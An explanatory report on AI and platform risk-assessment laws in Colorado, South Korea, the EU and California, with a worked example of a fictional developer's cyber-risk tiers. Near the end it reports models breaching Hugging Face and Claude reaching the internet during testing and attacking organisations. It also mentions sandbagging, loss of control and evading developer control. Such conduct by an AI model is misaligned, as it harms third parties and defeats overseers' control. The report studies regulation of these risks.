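Privacy advocates made the opposite complaint. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC objects that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The objection is serious because the new act mostly gives rights to individuals, while discrimination often shows up only across a group. Suppose Tamis's tool marks down foreign degrees. A rejected applicant can ask the retailer to correct wrong data, but the data is right, and the act does not require anyone to correct a score. A human reviewer might reverse that applicant's rejection, but the act no longer requires anyone to look for the pattern.

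Some civil rights groups supported the change. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and a disability rights coalition testified for the bill, as did the Colorado Technology Association. Consumer Reports, the research institute Data & Society, and the state's Chamber of Commerce wanted amendments.

Supporters may have liked its liability rules. A court that finds unlawful discrimination must divide the fault between the developer and the deployer, and neither can generally use a contract to shift its share of the liability to the other. Tamis would have a financial reason to test its tool if rejected applicants learn enough to sue. In October 2026, EPIC and two other groups asked the attorney general for stronger rules.

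### Did companies prepare anyway?

Companies had 20 months from the day Polis signed the 2024 act to its original start date, and some may have changed their tools by then. The state would have no official record of such changes, because the act did not require routine filings and the attorney general could not demand an assessment before the duties began. A survey could at least count the companies that said they were preparing.

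The available signs are indirect. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law Delay Keeps Employers Guessing What's Ahead* (2025) described employers as in "compliance limbo" after the first delay. A fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly (2025), written less than five months before the original start date, recorded that some state agencies had received no dedicated money for the act's requirements. This suggests that parts of the state government were not ready for the law, but it is weak evidence about private developers.

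Companies that waited avoided paying for assessments that the AI law will no longer require. Those that prepared early had already paid for them, and may be slower to start next time.

The new act does at least require the attorney general to report each year, from January 2028, how many cases the office filed and how many companies got 60 days to fix a violation, including those that failed to fix it. But this requirement expires on 1 January 2030, so there may be only two such reports. The change logs could show that Tamis altered its tool, but without an assessment to compare them with, they would be weak evidence of why.

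### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026 and also applies to companies abroad, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). It imposes duties on businesses that develop AI or offer AI-based products and services.

South Korea's AI Basic Act uses the term "high-impact AI" for high-risk AI. A system qualifies if it could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights and is used in a listed field. The fields include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, criminal investigation, school assessment, public services, hiring and lending. Companies classify their own systems and can ask the government to confirm the result. The act has a separate category for "high-performance" AI, with its own safety duties, and a system can belong to both categories, according to the Stimson Center's *South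 Korea's AI Basic Act*.

In South Korea, a company that offers high-impact AI must create and carry out a risk management plan. It must also have a plan to protect users, assign people to oversee the system, and be able to explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them as far as technically possible. It must keep records of what it did to make the system safe and reliable. These duties broadly resemble the EU's, but the company doesn't need a conformity assessment before it sells the system.

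Impact assessments have a weaker status in South Korea's act. Under Article 35, companies only have to "endeavour" to assess the effect on basic rights beforehand, although the law firm Shin & Kim lists the assessments among the act's requirements. The act also says that public bodies should give preference to products that have been assessed. A company that sells diagnostic software to state hospitals therefore has a much stronger commercial reason to do an assessment than one that sells CV software to private employers.

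South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won (Park, 2026), or about $20,000, a tiny fraction of the EU's maximum. A company that violates the duties for high-impact AI can be fined only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem. A company without a risk management plan could therefore wait for the order before writing one.

South Korea's government promised a grace period of at least one year for investigations and fines under its AI law, along with a support desk for companies, according to Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*. In December 2025 the science ministry had refused to suspend the law's duties, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. But the grace period should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to ministry documents quoted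 in IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, which also argues that the detailed rules narrowed the act's reach. Korean start-ups complained of vague language and the burden of compliance, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026).

South Korea is therefore a better test than Colorado of what companies do when a duty is in force but carries no immediate penalty. If many wrote risk management plans in 2026, they did so to satisfy customers, to win public contracts, because they felt obliged or because they expected fines later. Enquiries to the support desk could be an early measure of preparation, but companies that ask for help are probably more eager to comply than the rest. A company that wrongly decides its system is not high-impact may never contact the desk.

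Better evidence could come once investigations begin, in January 2027 at the earliest. Inspectors could check when each company wrote its plan and whether the product changed afterwards. If most of the plans date from the last weeks of the grace period, companies were probably responding more to the prospect of enforcement than to the duty itself.

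## Systemic risk reports by large online platforms in the EU

Since August 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required the largest online platforms to assess the risks of their own services, including the algorithms that choose which posts, products and advertisements each person sees. Companies have published three rounds of reports, and in 2026 the European Commission fined two of them for failing in these duties. No company has yet had to produce documentation under the AI Act's high-risk rules, so the EU has more experience with self-assessment under the DSA.

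### The yearly cycle

The duties apply to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as "very large", which means at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. They must assess "systemic" risks, which arise from how a service is built and used, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining systemic risk*. Article 34 sorts these risks into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content, including the sale of illegal goods
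- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of the child
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

For each risk, the company has to consider how severe and how probable the harm is. It also has to consider how its recommender system (the algorithm that picks what a user sees next), advertising system and content moderation affect the risk.

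| Step | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | The company | Within four months of designation, then every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks |
| "Reasonable, proportionate and effective" safeguards (Article 35) | The company | Once it has identified the risks |
| Independent audit (Article 37) | A firm that the company chooses and pays | At least once a year |
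| Response to the audit's recommendations (Article 37) | The company | Within a month of receiving them |
| Public versions of all these documents (Article 42) | The company | Within three months of receiving the audit report |

The independence rules are stricter than New York's. The auditor cannot have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, cannot keep the job for more than ten years in a row, and cannot take a fee that depends on the result. The company still pays the auditor, and experiments in pollution control suggest that this affects what auditors report.

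The Commission and national regulators receive the full documents, but the company may remove confidential material from the public versions. The public can still read a risk assessment and an audit of it, which is much more than it will see of a hiring tool's technical file under the AI Act.

### What the companies published

Nineteen services finished their first assessments by the end of summer 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *What to Do with the Long-Awaited DSA Systemic Risk Assessments*. The public could first read them in late November 2024. Albert (2024), in *DSA risk assessment reports*, noted that their publication had already raised questions about timelines, redactions and formats.

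*Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025), by the Knight Georgetown Institute, a research centre, called the first round of reports an important step towards transparency, since major platforms had never before reported on their risks in this way. But it also found that most of the assessments and audits did not cover platform design enough. They were vague about the data, metrics and methods behind their conclusions, and outside researchers lacked the data to check them. The reports are also hard to compare. Meta, for example, divided the DSA's list into seven risks and added an eighth category for deceptive and misleading content (Bernard, 2024, *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*).

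No outsider can reconstruct the rating that covers "rabbit holes" in TikTok's 2025 report, in which a feed recommends one video after another on the same theme. Isola (2026) examined the company's assessment of them in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* TikTok acknowledged that such repetition could harm people even if every video complied with its rules. But it grouped this danger with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, and gave the whole category one set of ratings. It rated severity medium-high, probability "likely", and risk medium-high before safeguards and medium after them.

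TikTok described the risks to minors and adults separately but gave them a single rating. Suppose a feed draws 2% of adults and 12% of minors into long runs of videos about self-harm. If nine users in ten are adults, the overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. A company that based its rating on the overall rate would understate the rate for minors by a factor of four.

A worse problem with the residual rating is that TikTok's evidence for it does not measure how well its main safeguard works. This safeguard, "dispersion", breaks up runs of similar videos that TikTok's rules allow. As evidence for the medium rating, TikTok cited how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, the number of removals does not show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

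TikTok could probably have produced better evidence. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review that described a control group of about 10% of users. TikTok did not give this group design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in 2022. Withholding a safety feature from children is very hard to defend, but a company that has done so can compare users with and without the feature and report how much it helps.

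### Changes between rounds

The second round of reports, in November 2025, was little better on elections and public debate. Two campaign groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), compared the two rounds in *From First to Second Iteration* and found no "substantive evolution" in how the companies understood or dealt with these risks. According to EPD, platforms still mostly blamed outside actors and did not consider the risks created by their own structure.

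The reports changed more in the third round. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. Snapchat added two risks, access by children under 13 and the recruitment of children into crime. Most companies had treated generative AI as an emerging threat a year earlier, but it now appears throughout the assessments. Google, for instance, added the risk of unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

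The guidelines may explain the change on child safety, because they gave companies something specific to measure themselves against. But public concern about children online was also growing, and a longer list of risks shows only that the report changed. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether that was all the AI-generated video on the platform or a small part of it, so the number is nearly useless for judging how well the labelling works.

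Regulators could help by identifying which companies' methods are best. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings national regulators together, must publish a yearly overview of the main risks and safeguards. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the Board's first overview as largely "a descriptive compilation of outputs". This is a missed opportunity, because regulators, unlike most researchers, can demand the evidence behind the reports.

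### What the auditors concluded

An auditor can give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. It may also decline to reach a conclusion if it explains why. In the first round, some auditors declined to judge compliance with duties that the Commission was already investigating. This was understandable, but it left readers without an independent opinion on the most disputed parts of the assessments.

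Auditors sometimes give failing ratings to the platforms that pay them. In 2026, Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that reasoning and rated the company non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row.

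Pornhub evidently did not give way after the first failing result. The DSA lets a company reject an auditor's recommendation if it explains its reasons and describes any alternative measures. A negative audit therefore has no automatic effect, but it gives the Commission a list of things to investigate.

### TikTok Lite and the missing assessment

In April 2024 TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Its rewards programme gave adults points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and they could exchange the points for things like Amazon vouchers. The Commission suspected that this could be addictive, especially for children who got past the age limit. It gave TikTok 24 hours to produce the risk assessment that the company should have made before the launch.

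TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the programme, and TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. TikTok then promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch a substitute. The Commission made that promise legally binding in August, 105 days after the case began.

The TikTok rewards case is the clearest example of an assessment duty changing a product, and the change happened because the assessment was missing. The Commission could ask for a document that should already have existed, without having to prove that the rewards harmed anyone, which could have taken years. The case ended without a ruling on whether TikTok had broken the law, so it left open what an adequate assessment would have contained.

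It was an easy case in one respect. TikTok gave up a new feature in two countries, and its main app continued as before.

### Temu and AliExpress

Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, did produce an assessment. In May 2026 the Commission fined it €200 million because the assessment was bad. European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three main faults in the 2024 document:

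- It relied on general information about online shopping and not on evidence about Temu itself.
- It seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products.
- It did not properly assess whether Temu's recommendations, and the influencers it pays to promote products, could spread those products further.

The Commission established the second fault through tests of products that an independent organisation bought from Temu as an ordinary customer would. A "very high percentage" of the chosen phone chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could suffocate a child. Customs and product safety authorities had also recorded high rates of non-compliance. New York's agency, by contrast, mostly read what employers had posted. The Commission's press release gives no failure rates, even though it faults Temu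 for a lack of specific evidence.

*EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that a complaint about Temu by the European consumer organisation BEUC in May 2024 helped to start the case. BEUC later published tests that found chemicals linked to reproductive harm in toys, at up to 240 times the legal limit. The article also reports that Temu called the fine disproportionate and objected that the decision concerned its first assessment, which it said did not reflect its current systems.

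A company's first attempt may deserve some leniency, but Temu did not need official guidance to know that it should examine its own products. The complaint about timing is stronger, because the Commission took until 2026 to rule on a 2024 document, and Temu's business could have changed a great deal by then.

According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), the Commission accepted Temu's corrective plan in October. Temu will assess its own platform specifically, examine its recommender systems and the limits of its moderation, and use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its safeguards work. It has four months to produce an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026.

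Three weeks later, the Commission issued preliminary findings that Temu's safeguards were also inadequate. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) reports that Temu had identified toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but did not prioritise them for physical checks. Temu often failed to follow up on spot checks, and a trader whose shop it closed could keep selling through another. If the findings hold up, Temu's list of high-risk products was accurate but amounted to symbolic compliance, because the company did little to act on it.

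AliExpress, another Chinese marketplace, avoided a fine in June 2025 by making binding commitments on some of its practices, but the Commission continued to investigate illegal products. In July 2026 it fined the company €550 million, the highest penalty under the DSA so far, as Corder (2026) reports in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*. AliExpress had until 20 October to submit a plan to remedy its failure to assess and reduce systemic risks. It also called the fine disproportionate and said it had invested substantially in risk assessment.

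### TikTok's main feed

The Commission has since turned to the algorithm central to TikTok's business. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings against the app's addictive design, including the endless scroll. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called them "categorically false". The Commission issued findings on the protection of minors in July and on rabbit holes in November.

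The November case concerns the same assessment duty that Isola examined. The Commission found that TikTok had named some of the risks in its assessments but had not analysed them properly or adopted adequate safeguards. Martin reports that officials obtained internal documents and data and analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. They said they did not need the exact algorithm to reach these conclusions.

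This suggests that regulators of other AI systems can test what a system does to people even if they cannot inspect all its code. But officials are keeping their test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so outside researchers cannot yet judge how strong the evidence is. TikTok has the right to examine and contest the evidence.

The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations more on what users say they want to see and less on signals such as how long they watch. This would cost TikTok far more than dropping a rewards programme did. The maximum fine is 6% of global turnover, which would be about $11 billion if TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reached the $186 billion in sales it reportedly hoped for in 2025. As of early December 2026, the Commission's findings were still preliminary.

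### Whether the companies changed

Enforcement has done more than the published reports to change what platforms do. TikTok withdrew its rewards programme two days after the Commission threatened to suspend it, and Temu agreed to redo its risk assessment after it was fined. Two rounds of reports and much criticism led to no comparable change in how platforms described election risks, and Pornhub kept its policy despite a negative audit.

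The comparison may somewhat understate the reports' effect, because it misses any changes that companies made quietly. The reports also made enforcement easier. The Commission could compare Temu's assessment with the chargers and toys, and TikTok could hardly claim to have been unaware of rabbit holes after discussing them in its own report.

It is too early to tell whether harm has fallen. Temu's interim assessment could provide some evidence if its metrics are good, but Temu will choose and report them. The Commission could get better evidence by repeating its test purchases with the same kinds of products, chosen in the same way. If far fewer chargers failed, Temu's customers would probably be safer, although the fine, new customs rules and pressure from consumer groups could all have contributed to the improvement.

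The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Martin writes that officials told reporters the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision.

### Grok and ChatGPT

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X got its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. None of the three annual reports she examined mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls sufficient.

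Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a "related system", which the DSA also covers, so X should have assessed it. The argument is convincing because people could use the chatbot inside X and post the results there. X avoided this assessment in a similar way to New York employers, who can escape a much less important audit by deciding that their software falls outside the law. Unlike those employers' decisions, X's reports are public, so Vergnolle could see what was missing.

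In its 2026 assessment, X acknowledged that AI features can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir note that X treated the problem mostly as one of images made elsewhere. The Commission's investigation is still open.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, bringing it under these duties. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated under the DSA, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the law's data access rules to investigate another AI search feature, Google's AI Overviews, and whether these summaries above the search results take readers away from news sites.

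ChatGPT's designation is based on its 159.1 million search users in the EU, but many conversations with it involve no web search. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) see a case for treating the chat function as a related system, which OpenAI would then have to assess. If OpenAI takes a narrower view, as X did with Grok, its assessment could cover risks to a teenager who searches for news through ChatGPT but not to one who talks to it about suicide.

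OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must assess ChatGPT's effects on minors, mental well-being and elections, among other things, and vetted researchers will be able to request data to check the results. The first platforms published nothing until about 15 months after their duties began, so the public may not see OpenAI's assessment until spring 2028.

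## The EU code of practice for the most capable models

The Digital Services Act covers ChatGPT as a service, and the AI Act covers the models behind it. A general-purpose model can write code, summarise a contract and plan a holiday, so its provider can't assess it for one intended purpose the way Tamis assesses its CV tool. Providers of the most advanced models must instead look for large-scale dangers in what the model can do.

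### Which models, and who signed

The AI Act calls the most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It defines systemic risk more narrowly than the Digital Services Act does. The risk must come from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model. As a rough test, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate other models.

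Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts wrote for the Commission. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models.

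A company that signs the code can follow it to show that it complies with the Act, though following the code is not conclusive proof. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says this route means less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must prove compliance some other way.

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. The total slightly overstates the safety chapter's reach, because many of the 21 are small firms that probably have no model it applies to. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list. The list doesn't show whether an absent company refused to sign or is still deciding.

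### From a list of dangers to a decision

Before release, a signatory has to write a safety framework that sets out its risk tiers, the safeguards each tier requires, and when it expects to reach the next one. It then assesses the model in six steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of many people or of important decision-makers. The company must also look for others, such as risks to privacy, mental health or democratic processes.
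2. **Build scenarios** of how each risk could turn into harm.
3. **Evaluate the model.** Testers must try to get its best performance, including by matching the skill of likely attackers, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms.
4. **Estimate the probability and severity of harm.** The result can be a number or a label such as "moderate".
5. **Compare the results with the tiers.** For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The company adds a safety margin for errors in its tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail.
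6. **Decide whether to proceed.** If the risk is not acceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Suppose Halden, a fictional developer, is about to release a model that is good at coding. Its framework has three tiers for cyberattacks.

| Tier | What the model can do | What Halden must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help a beginner write simple malware | Train the model to refuse |
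| 2 | Break into at least 50% of 40 simulated office networks without human help | Filter requests and answers, and keep expected damage below €50 million a year |
| 3 | Break into at least 50% of 40 simulated networks as well defended as a power company's | Not release it to the public |

With only 40 networks, chance can move a score near 50% by about 15 percentage points either way. Halden allows another five points for attackers who build better tools after the release. This gives a safety margin of 20 points, so Halden treats a score of 30% as reaching Tier 2.

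In the first test, the model breaks into 10 networks, or 25%, which is below the Tier 2 threshold. But the testers had given it no hacking tools, and it refused some of the tasks. When they repeat the test with the tools and a version of the model that doesn't refuse, it breaks into 16 networks, or 40%. That puts it in Tier 2, even though the nominal threshold is 50%. It does far worse on the better-defended networks and remains well below Tier 3.

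Halden then estimates the harm. It assumes that 200 criminal groups will try to use the model in its first year, and that without safeguards 5% of them would each carry out one attack they could not have managed otherwise. Those 10 attacks, at an average of €20 million in damage each, would cost €200 million. Halden's new filter stops 90% of attempts, which would cut the damage to €20 million if each group tried only once. But groups can try again, and if each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, a group that makes *k* attempts gets through with probability 1 − 0.9^*k*.

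| Attempts per group | Chance of getting through | Expected attacks | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.0 | €20 million |
| 2 | 19% | 1.9 | €38 million |
| 10 | 65% | 6.5 | €130 million |

So the filter is not enough on its own. Halden postpones the release, adds a system that bans an account after two suspicious requests, and repeats the assessment. If the bans work, expected damage is €38 million and Halden can release the model, but it can't if banned groups can open new accounts.

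Halden chose every number in this example, since the code prescribes none of them. With a smaller margin, the model would have stayed in Tier 1. Halden has about as much discretion over these numbers as Tamis had over its acceptable error rate. It could also have avoided some of these awkward calculations by calling the risk "moderate".

Under the code, outside evaluators who do not depend financially on Halden must also test the model, a check that Tamis will not face. The exception is if Halden searches early and finds nobody qualified, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

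A second exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. The earlier model can be one that was released before the code and never went through this process, if the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The exception is unlikely to cover a new flagship model, which should outscore the old ones, but it could spare a cheaper, smaller model from outside testing.

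### The Model Report

Tamis can keep its technical file in a drawer until an authority asks for it. Halden must send the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. The main contents are:

- how Halden built the model, what it can do, and how people use it, including to develop other models
- why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail
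- all evaluation results that matter to the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the safeguards and their limitations
- reports from outside evaluators, where available
- plans for developing the model over the next six months

The random samples are a good idea because a reader might see from them that the model failed a task when a tool crashed, and so that the score understates what it can do. The conditions for failure are also useful, because Halden would have to write that its case depends on bans stopping criminals after two attempts, and the AI Office could later ask whether the bans had worked that way.

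| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Halden releases the model | The AI Office gets the report by the release, or up to 15 business days later if it trusts Halden's good faith and has an interim report |
| Halden plans a change that undermines its case for release | New assessment and report finished before the change goes on the market |
| An incident, near miss or new finding undermines the case | Updated report within "a reasonable amount of time" |
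| None of these happens | Update every six months for Halden's most capable models, unless nothing material has changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model is similarly safe or safer |

The AI Office gets each updated report within five business days after the company approves it, with no redactions except those required by national security law. But the code does not make Halden wait for anyone's approval before releasing a model, and a report that arrives on release day gives officials no time to object first.

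The public may see very little. Halden must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards. California's SB 53 requires some publication, so Europeans may learn more about a model from a document written to comply with California law.

### Who is responsible inside the company

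Commitment 8 of the code divides the work of managing risk into four responsibilities. A company can arrange them differently, but one that follows the arrangement below is presumed to have defined them clearly enough.

| Responsibility | The work | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise the whole process | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | The executives in charge of research and products |
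| Support and monitoring | Help the owners, check on them and conduct risk assessments | An executive with no responsibility for research or products |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the process is adequate | The head of internal audit, for example |

At Halden, the head of research wants to release the model and is responsible for the risk of cyberattacks. The chief risk officer runs the test on the 40 networks. Internal audit checks that the report uses the 40% score, not the earlier 25%, and tells the board committee if it doesn't.

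The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) focuses on this division because it most needs clarification. It interprets the text, compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a detailed checklist. It also covers the rest of Commitment 8, which requires companies to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a "healthy risk culture".

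Assigning risk assessment to someone other than the person seeking the launch partly addresses Selbst's concern about discretion. The chief risk officer and the auditor still face pressure to approve a launch, however, because they work for a company that earns nothing from a model it holds back.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before that date, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

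The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 providers, on separate tracks for safety and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

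By then it had two serious incidents to deal with. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September a Commission spokesman told reporters that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

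In October the AI Office sent both companies requests about the incidents. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

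Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Four months of enforcement have produced requests for information but no announced investigation or fine under these rules.

A case would face a legal obstacle because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, while legal experts doubt that the Act covers this. The code is clearer than the Act on this point, because its signatories, including both companies, promise to assess risks during development as well as after release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, so the Commission might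 show that a company broke its promise and still be unable to fine it.

The AI Office may find it easier to use the Model Reports. The code gives a serious incident as an example of a reason to update the report on any similar model already on sale. The office could ask OpenAI and Anthropic for those updates without settling whether the Act covers the tests. The Commission also got its quick result against TikTok Lite because of a missing document.

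Checking whether a report is true takes more work. In an open letter that Uuk also summarises, three civil society groups warn that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including evaluation results. Thirty-six people could probably rerun a few of the most important tests each year, but they could not repeat everything that the large developers report, especially if those companies release new models every few months.

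### Whether the code has changed companies' practice

CSET judges that the safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". If so, companies that follow it should now be doing things they did not do before. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline for checking this. It collects passages from leading companies' public documents that match each safety measure in the code's third draft. It came out in July 2025, the same month as the final code, so it describes practice before the code and can't measure the code's effect.

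Repeating the exercise today would give only a weak before-and-after comparison. Companies may leave much of what they do out of their public summaries. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, has published a free template with sections on most of the code's requirements, from risk tiers to the allocation of responsibilities. A company that filled it in would score well even if its engineers worked exactly as before. California's law now applies to several of the same companies, which makes it harder to credit any improvement to the EU.

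The AI Office is better placed to do this study. Every updated Model Report must come with a changelog explaining what the company changed and why. If Halden recorded in its changelog that the filter had failed against repeated attempts and that account bans followed, officials would have evidence that the assessment changed the product. They could publish how often that happens without naming any company.

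## California's law on frontier AI transparency

Under the EU's code, Halden sends its Model Report to officials and may publish only a summary, or nothing. California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish their safety rules and follow them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California was the first state to pass a statute specifically on the safety of frontier models.

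### Which companies and which risks

The law (GovBuddy, *SB 53*) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has most of the law's duties.

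Revenue is a questionable test because a start-up could raise billions from investors and train a very dangerous model, but would not need a safety framework until it earned enough from customers. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update these definitions.

SB 53 covers only "catastrophic" risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

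- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

California's law covers a much narrower set of dangers than the EU's. The ten criminal attacks that Halden expected without its filter, at €20 million each, would probably not count in California, because each is far too small and humans would be directing the model.

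### What a developer has to produce

| Document | Who owes it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | At all times, with a review every year | The public |
| Basic transparency report, with the model's intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summary of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large developers | In the same report | The public |
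| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it | The Office of Emergency Services |

A system card can serve as the transparency report, so a company that has already published a good one has little to add. The company may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

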